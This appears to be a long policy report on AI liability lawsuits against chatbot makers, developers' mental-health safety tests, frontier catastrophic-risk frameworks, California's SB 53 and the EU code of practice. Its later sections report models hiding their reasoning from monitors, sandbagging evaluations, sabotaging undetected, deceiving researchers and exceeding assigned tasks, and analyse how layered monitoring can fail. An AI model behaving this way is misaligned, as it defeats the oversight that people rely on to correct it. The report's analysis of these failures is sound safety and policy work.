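State attorneys general can sue without representing a particular victim. In 2026, Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction among the dangers that Florida says the company failed to warn about.

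On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

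A state suing under consumer protection law can compare what the company told the public with what it knew, and generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Internal test results and staff warnings therefore become central evidence. The states' complaints cite several whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but conceded that no system can be perfect. It also called for industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Two months earlier, the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards.

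### What OpenAI measured

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and introduce parental controls within a month. It said the work was already under way, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted it.

OpenAI published the first detailed figures on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing signs of trouble and the replies it wanted. They covered three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

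OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-5, on October 3 and compared it with older models in three ways. It estimated how often replies in real use did not comply with its taxonomies. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. And it ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
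|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Drop in substandard replies in real use, from August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Drop in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, from GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Automated score, August's GPT-5 to October's | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The suicide figure counts users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. Any population that large includes many people in distress, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect when counting such rare conversations.

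The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. Two people who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the clinicians approved more than half of the replies, chance agreement would be higher and their margin over it smaller. The automated score measures compliance with OpenAI's own taxonomies, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of replies were safe, or that most clinicians would approve of them.

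The percentage drops also don't show how many bad replies remain. A 39% drop could take the rate from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the error rates in its tests would overstate those in ordinary use. The tests are therefore good for comparing models but poor for estimating how many people a model will harm. Waymo can compare its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers. OpenAI's figures describe replies, and nobody has a comparable count of the suicides that ChatGPT contributed to or prevented.

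The same results appeared alongside OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests. OpenAI was already testing new models for suicide and self-harm, and it now added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. This is probably the most lasting change of the period, since future models will be tested for the same problems even if no one sues over them.

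### One question or a long conversation

In the usual safety test, evaluators ask a model one dangerous question and check whether it refuses. McBain and colleagues (2025) ran a careful version of this test in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, but the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels.

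That result says little about someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 times, at random. It would score 99.9% on a test of single questions, yet over 1,000 replies to one distressed user, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A model's earlier replies influence its later ones, so real failures are not random. If the model has accepted that strangers are watching the user, its later replies may build on that idea. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For the October update, it wrote a new set of long conversations based on real scenarios and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them.

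*The Psychogenic Machine*, an independent 2025 study by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. In each scenario, a simulated user's delusion gradually deepens and the user asks for assistance with something harmful. The researchers scored every reply for whether it confirmed the delusion, enabled the harm or suggested help. The models suggested help in only about a third of the turns that called for it, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the harmful plan, which a test built from explicit questions would miss.

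Twelve turns is still short compared with the thousands of chats described in the Raine complaint, and the simulated user follows a script, while a real user might leave, calm down or phone a friend. But the study measured the right kind of failure, and people with no stake in the models designed the test.

### What counts as evidence

In a product liability case, a safety test is one piece of evidence among several. User complaints and employee warnings can show that the company knew about a danger. Internal documents can show what it did next, including whether it shortened a test or overruled someone who wanted to delay. Plaintiffs can obtain this evidence through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records.

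OpenAI's prevalence estimates will make it difficult to argue that suicidal users are unforeseeable, but whether a company can foresee what a particular user will do is a separate question. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

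Measuring a danger can therefore increase a company's legal exposure, which might tempt it to measure less. The law partly offsets this by also holding companies responsible for dangers they should have known about. Courts could help by giving credit to companies that test early and act on the results.

Showing that a safer design was possible is harder for a chatbot than for a ladder. The National Law Review article cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces the words it does. If no engineer wrote the harmful sentence, there may be no single part to redesign. But a plaintiff can compare two versions of a model on the same conversations without explaining how either works, and OpenAI's October results are such a comparison. California courts admit evidence of later safety improvements in strict liability cases,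 but not to prove negligence. OpenAI could still argue that the improved design was not available when Adam Raine died six months earlier.

A safer design also has drawbacks, and a fair test has to count them. Suppose 1,500 of a million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and a safeguard detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,200 users and wrongly flag almost 5,000. The false alarms seem a minor drawback if the safeguard only shows a crisis line number, but calling the police could do serious harm.

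Some safeguards may make little difference to ordinary users. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising danger that becomes clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. If that result holds up, a company will find it hard to argue that such a safeguard makes its product worse.

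### Harms without an identifiable victim

OpenAI can estimate how many users are in crisis only by analysing their private conversations. Better detection misses fewer emergencies but requires more analysis of intimate messages, nearly all from people in no danger. A safety test records the missed emergencies but not the loss of privacy. In a separate proposed class action, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users allege that outside contractors read conversations without consent. A class action can combine small harms to many people, but those people first have to discover what happened and persuade a court that it was unlawful.

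An average score can also hide discrimination, as it did with the benefits agent. If a chatbot handled 93% of crisis conversations well in English and 73% in Spanish, and one in ten of those conversations was in Spanish, it would score 91% overall, the same as GPT-5 on self-harm. OpenAI's announcement reports results by type of crisis but not by users' language, sex or ethnicity.

Product liability also does little before anyone is hurt, because a claim requires an injury. The states' lawsuits try to go further by raising the danger of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tested such agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want restrictions on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. These demands address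 catastrophic risk through laws meant for misleading advertising. A court may accept that OpenAI misled consumers and still decide that courts should not supervise AI research.

### Does liability adapt faster than regulation?

There is a good case for using existing product law to address these harms. Judge Conway applied it to a chatbot seven months after Garcia sued, and AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from her ruling that courts can handle AI harms without new doctrines. By comparison, the EU's rules for hiring tools will begin to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Judges can hear evidence about emotional reliance before a standards committee has defined it, and discovery can uncover dangers that legislators didn't anticipate.

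However, adapting quickly does not settle what is safe. Conway's ruling does not bind the California court, where a central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product. Settlements pay families without establishing whether a design was defective, and confidential ones can keep the evidence from other developers. OpenAI has written its own definitions, chosen its own test conversations and decided what score is good enough to release a model. A regulator could require every developer to run the same long-conversation tests and publish the results by group, which a damages award to one family would not do.

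Chatbot cases also suit the courts unusually well. The victim can be identified, and the company has a record of every message, so lawyers can read what the chatbot said before the death. People whom Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged, or whom a hiring tool left off a shortlist, seldom have a comparable record. Liability may keep improving how chatbots treat people in crisis while doing much less for people who can't tell that an AI system has harmed them.

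## Catastrophic-risk thresholds at the frontier developers

Product liability cases begin with an injury, whereas the frontier safety frameworks published by the largest AI developers aim to prevent disasters that have not yet happened. In each framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one, as do smaller developers such as xAI and Cohere. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what such policies share, including efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests and commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

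### From a feared attack to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in the most detail. The company starts with a threat model, a description of the ways severe harm could happen. In biology, one scenario is a terrorist attack by people with only basic scientific training.

OpenAI then sets a capability threshold for that scenario. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

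OpenAI's biology questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and include practical problems such as fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to measure the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on the automated tests suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. Experts can follow up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better ways to draw it out.

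The word "meaningful" leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose 8 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for the task with 2021 tools, and 20 of 100 complete it with the model's help. The threshold's wording doesn't settle whether that increase of 12 percentage points is enough to count as meaningful.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the group reviews the safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, or restricting who gets access. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers, automated filters that serve as safeguards.

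Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the next threshold, "Critical", also needs them during development. An advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

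### What the three frameworks track

The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main capabilities with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, high-stakes sabotage | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, evading oversight |
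| Loss of control | Mostly in "research categories" without thresholds | Covered as sabotage by the model | Thresholds for reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | No threshold | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In its rewrite, Anthropic also withdrew its pledge to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The company now publishes regular risk reports, in which it estimates the overall level of risk and defends that estimate.

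OpenAI's rules for choosing which capabilities to track explain much of its column. It sets a threshold for a capability only if the route to harm is plausible, testers can measure it, and the harm would be severe, not already possible with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

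Discrimination easily meets the requirement that testers can measure it, as New York's impact ratios show. But it doesn't kill thousands of people, and it isn't a new harm, since employers could already discriminate in 2021. Loss of control could be severe enough, but OpenAI considers the threat models for long-range autonomy and for models that copy themselves too immature for full tracking. It therefore studies them as research categories, along with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement covers part of the danger, since AI research that accelerates suddenly could outpace the people overseeing it.

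OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and often needs a society-wide response. It would instead rely on usage rules and investigations of influence operations, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The timing looks convenient, though OpenAI says the "medium" level had played no operational role.

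Persuasion returned to OpenAI's policy a year later, in May 2026, when the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). This one does cover harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the company now works from two lists of risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The news site TensorFeed describes the newer document as the part of OpenAI's policy that "the law can actually hold it to".

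### California's number

The California law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report certain incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

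New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which made it closely match California's law, including the threshold of 50 people. The act takes effect in January 2027.

A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could therefore count as a catastrophe under California and New York law but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Many other harms meet neither definition, however common they are. If a court found that a chatbot had contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, for example, each would be a separate incident with one death, and none would involve a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control.

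The benefits agent from the worked example wrongly refuses 2% of claims. If a national government used it on 10 million claims worth $4,000 each, it would wrongly deny 200,000 people a total of $800 million. That is under California's limit, even if a court agreed to count lost benefits as property and a year of refusals as one incident. A dollar threshold also gives less weight to poor people's losses, because they have less to lose. Invasions of privacy and unequal treatment don't count at all unless they lead to physical injury or a large loss of property.

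### GPT-6 Astra's results

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, its then-unreleased flagship model, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in any category.

The 2025 framework's guideline for such a model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of its development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model became this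 capable, but it had not yet done so eleven days after the first announcement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted the plan as an admission that the old framework was out of date.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and confirmed that it had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a limited group of testers would get its most advanced cyber capabilities first.

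The findings below come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which opens the model's system card. The last column combines the overview with the framework's rules, because OpenAI doesn't sort its results by their consequences.

| Result | Finding | Could it stop release? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Critical | Yes, without sufficient safeguards |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | Yes, as evidence that the safeguards work |
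| Alignment evaluation before internal use | Now a blocking step | Yes, it can stop staff from using a model at all |
| Simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | About half as many serious flags as Sol | No automatic consequence |
| Ease of monitoring the model's reasoning | Worse than Sol | No automatic consequence |
| Behaviour in browsers and workplace software | Fewer destructive or unauthorised actions | No automatic consequence |
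| Replies to unsafe requests and to under-18s | Safer than Sol | No automatic consequence |

None of the overview's seven main points concerns discrimination.

OpenAI reads a model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before answering, to catch bad behaviour. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform in evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mostly under such instructions, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. But the result deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because every capability threshold depends on testers seeing the best a model can do, and a model that can hide its abilities weakens them all.

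OpenAI also calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique of the system card on LessWrong, objects that this is not the same as scoring better on alignment tests: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." The objection is fair. Half as many flags is an improvement, but the overview gives no rate, so readers can't tell whether serious misbehaviour is common or rare. The tests also change. On September 22, less than three weeks after release, OpenAI added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment evaluations, according to the system card's change log (OpenAI, 2026).

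### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment results. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

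The 2025 framework has no threshold for deceitfulness, but it gives alignment evidence an indirect role. Once a model is dangerous enough to need protection against its own misbehaviour, OpenAI can argue that it is safe because it shows few signs of deception or scheming. With results like these, OpenAI would have struggled to make that argument for GPT-6.1 Astra, which succeeded a model at the Critical level.

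This is good evidence that a propensity evaluation can block a release, because OpenAI gave up a product in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence of how badly a model must score to be blocked, because the framework sets no pass mark for alignment and outsiders can't tell how much more deceptive GPT-6.1 was than the model OpenAI had released a few weeks before.

### Anthropic's revised risk estimate

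Anthropic's risk reports draw conclusions that are broader than any single test result. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low". By September, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low". Months of planned evaluation had supported the earlier estimate, but Anthropic raised it because it had become more uncertain after disclosing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

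The same system card covers the separate risk that the models will speed up AI research. Anthropic judged that the models' ability to accelerate its own research was in line with current trends, and reports that METR's outside test findings were consistent with this.

Developers have also relied on their models' limited capabilities as a reason to think them safe. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that these limits had so far given it confidence that its models were safe to release in the areas it tracks. With Astra, it could no longer rely on them in cybersecurity. A developer that can't rely on its model's limits needs evidence about what the model tends to do.

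### Can behaviour prove the absence of a hidden aim?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that even well-designed behavioural tests cannot show that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it suspects a test produces the same clean record as a model without one, so a tester can't tell from the record which model produced it. The paper accepts that watching behaviour is enough to show that a capability exists or to put bounds on bias.

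Some arithmetic shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective. Harmless models always pass the tests, and a model with the hidden objective passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the model has the objective is

0.1*q*/(0.1*q* + 0.9).

If the tests catch nine in ten such models, *q* is 0.1 and the chance falls to 1.1%. If the model usually recognises tests and *q* is 0.9, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Running the same tests a thousand more times barely helps if the model recognises them every time. Behavioural evidence can therefore be useful, contrary to a literal reading of the paper's title, but how useful depends on *q*, which nobody knows for a new model. According to research from OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment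 tests.

Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model instead. They cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and those with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team denied access to data. But independent testers usually lack the access to a model's internals that these methods need.

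In real use, probes would also raise many false alarms, like the suicide safeguard in the earlier example. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of a probe's alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that research into models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and they ask for pilot schemes before any legal requirement.

They also criticise SB 53 for keeping the catastrophic-risk claims of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, while dropping its means of verification, including third-party checks and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. They wrongly include civil penalties in the list of what was dropped. SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a company can satisfy much of the law by publishing documents about itself.

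### The developers' reply

OpenAI concedes much of the criticism. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that try to expose bad behaviour. It also explains where each falls short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would take the form of safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

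OpenAI's main argument is that no single test has to prove a model harmless if several layers protect against a mistake. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these layers as isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before and during internal use, and further protection after release. The monitoring covers behaviour and also the model's internal activity, which the first stage inspects at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

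Layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, monitoring misses one attempt in 100, and isolation fails to contain one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that a dangerous attempt gets past both layers is one in 10 million per task. But a model capable enough to fool the alignment tests may also be able to fool the monitors and break out of its environment. If the same skill defeated every layer, the chance would be close to one in 1,000. Astra's occasional success in evading monitors is a reason to expect the failures to be at least partly related.

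Outsiders also need a way to check that the layers exist and work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for independent auditors with deep access to confidential information, because companies "checking their own homework" has a poor record in other industries. They propose four levels of assurance but consider the top two not yet feasible, including the only level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. OpenAI moved in this direction in November. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Staff at three of these organisations helped write the auditing proposal, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as relevant experience.

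### Why bias has no threshold

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping discrimination out of these frameworks. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms, including bias, elsewhere in its safety work. Discrimination is also already illegal under existing laws. Bias depends partly on how a customer uses a model, so a developer can't, for example, calculate an impact ratio for a supermarket's job applicants. Withholding a model from everybody would be a crude response to bias that appears only in hiring.

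Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, objects that the boundary decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Most frameworks have no trigger for a model that performs worse for one racial group or systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, jobs or criminal justice. Silva argues that this omission spreads because the frameworks influence which evaluations people build, and the evaluations influence which research gets funding. Silva traces the omission to the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. OpenAI's five criteria are enough to explain it without that history, but they don't justify it, because OpenAI chose them.

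The argument that other laws already cover discrimination is weaker than it sounds. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, New York City's audits are scarce, and the US government now opposes the legal theory that covers most discrimination by software. Reviews under those laws also tend to cover one employer or agency at a time. If 1,000 employers use the same model and each wrongly denies five applicants an interview because of it, 5,000 people lose out, but each employer's figures may look like chance. The developer is in the best position to test for a flaw that all its customers share.

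Two companies do cover discrimination. Silva reports that the framework of NVIDIA, the chipmaker, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. NVIDIA's approach addresses the concern about crude responses, because crossing its threshold leads to a review and does not automatically stop a release.

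Seth and Sankarapu also think behavioural tests can measure bias adequately. Before each release, a developer could give its model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and refer any large gap in the scores to a committee like NVIDIA's. Employers would still have to check their own results, because a model that treats names equally may mark people down for career gaps or where they live.

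## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

Most developers' frameworks leave out discrimination, but the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties on systemic risk. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights, but they assess these in full only if they conclude the risks are systemic.

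### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model.

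The extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because it has many users. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, give the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a possible candidate.

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the drafting. Signing is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in other ways. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that developers who follow the code get a "presumption of compliance", but European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards create such a presumption. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety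 chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, also states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

### The four specified risks

The final text defines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the text lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes.

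Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It is the only one of the four risks whose description mentions fundamental rights, and it includes exploiting people because of a protected characteristic. A model that helped someone target an ethnic minority with false voting information could fall under it, but one that ranked the same people's job applications lower would not, because it would treat them unfairly without manipulating anyone.

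The list has already affected what developers cover, since OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its 2026 governance framework partly to comply with the code.

### How discrimination came off the list

The first draft of the code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, included discrimination in its main list of systemic risks and committed signatories to base their assessments on that list. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) gives the six types of risk as offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

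The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, wanted the discrimination entry to be broader. It objected to the words "large-scale" and asked the drafters to reconsider how they weighed each risk's probability against its severity. The second draft, published in December 2024, still listed "large-scale illegal discrimination" among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*.

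In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list, along with privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. That list also included risks other than rights violations, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

| Version | Discrimination | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
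| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list, if large-scale | Additional risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal | Additional risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Signatories must consider it, and assess it in full if they find it systemic | Same as discrimination |

The final text partly reverses the third draft. Signatories must now list possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The third draft required risk tiers (levels of danger defined in advance) only for the four selected risks, while the final text requires tiers or other acceptance criteria for every risk a signatory identifies as systemic.

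### The drafters' reasons

The legal argument for the change rests on the word "specific", which the drafters take to mean that the Act covers only risks arising from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so on this reading ordinary bias does not qualify.

The drafters also thought that risks to rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws" (quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). They named the Act's rules for AI systems, the GDPR, and the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets. Finally, they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

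Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, 5Rights Foundation and ARTICLE 19, replied in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They pointed out that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited meaningfully tried to address human rights. A code that copied those frameworks would therefore have the same omissions. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote separately to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and insisted that a model's reach alone could make a risk systemic.

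Both sides have some support in the Act. Its definition includes the word "specific", which the drafters could not ignore. But recital 110, which explains the definition, mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Act, report that legislators deliberately took the recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. Legislators would have had little reason to include discrimination if it could hardly ever count as systemic.

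CDT also cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, because it treats privacy as a systemic risk. This is weaker evidence because the report uses "systemic" more broadly than the Act does, including effects such as job losses.

The disagreement about reach has practical consequences. Suppose an older model unfairly rejects one job applicant in 200 and screens a million people a year, while a new model unfairly rejects one in 400 but screens 100 million. The new model's rate is half as high, but it unfairly rejects 250,000 people a year, compared with the older model's 5,000. A signatory could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since the older model has the higher rate. A critic could answer that employers use the new model so widely because it is so capable. The final text favours the signatory, because it lists being specific to high-impact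 capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk and growing with a model's reach as only a "contributing" one.

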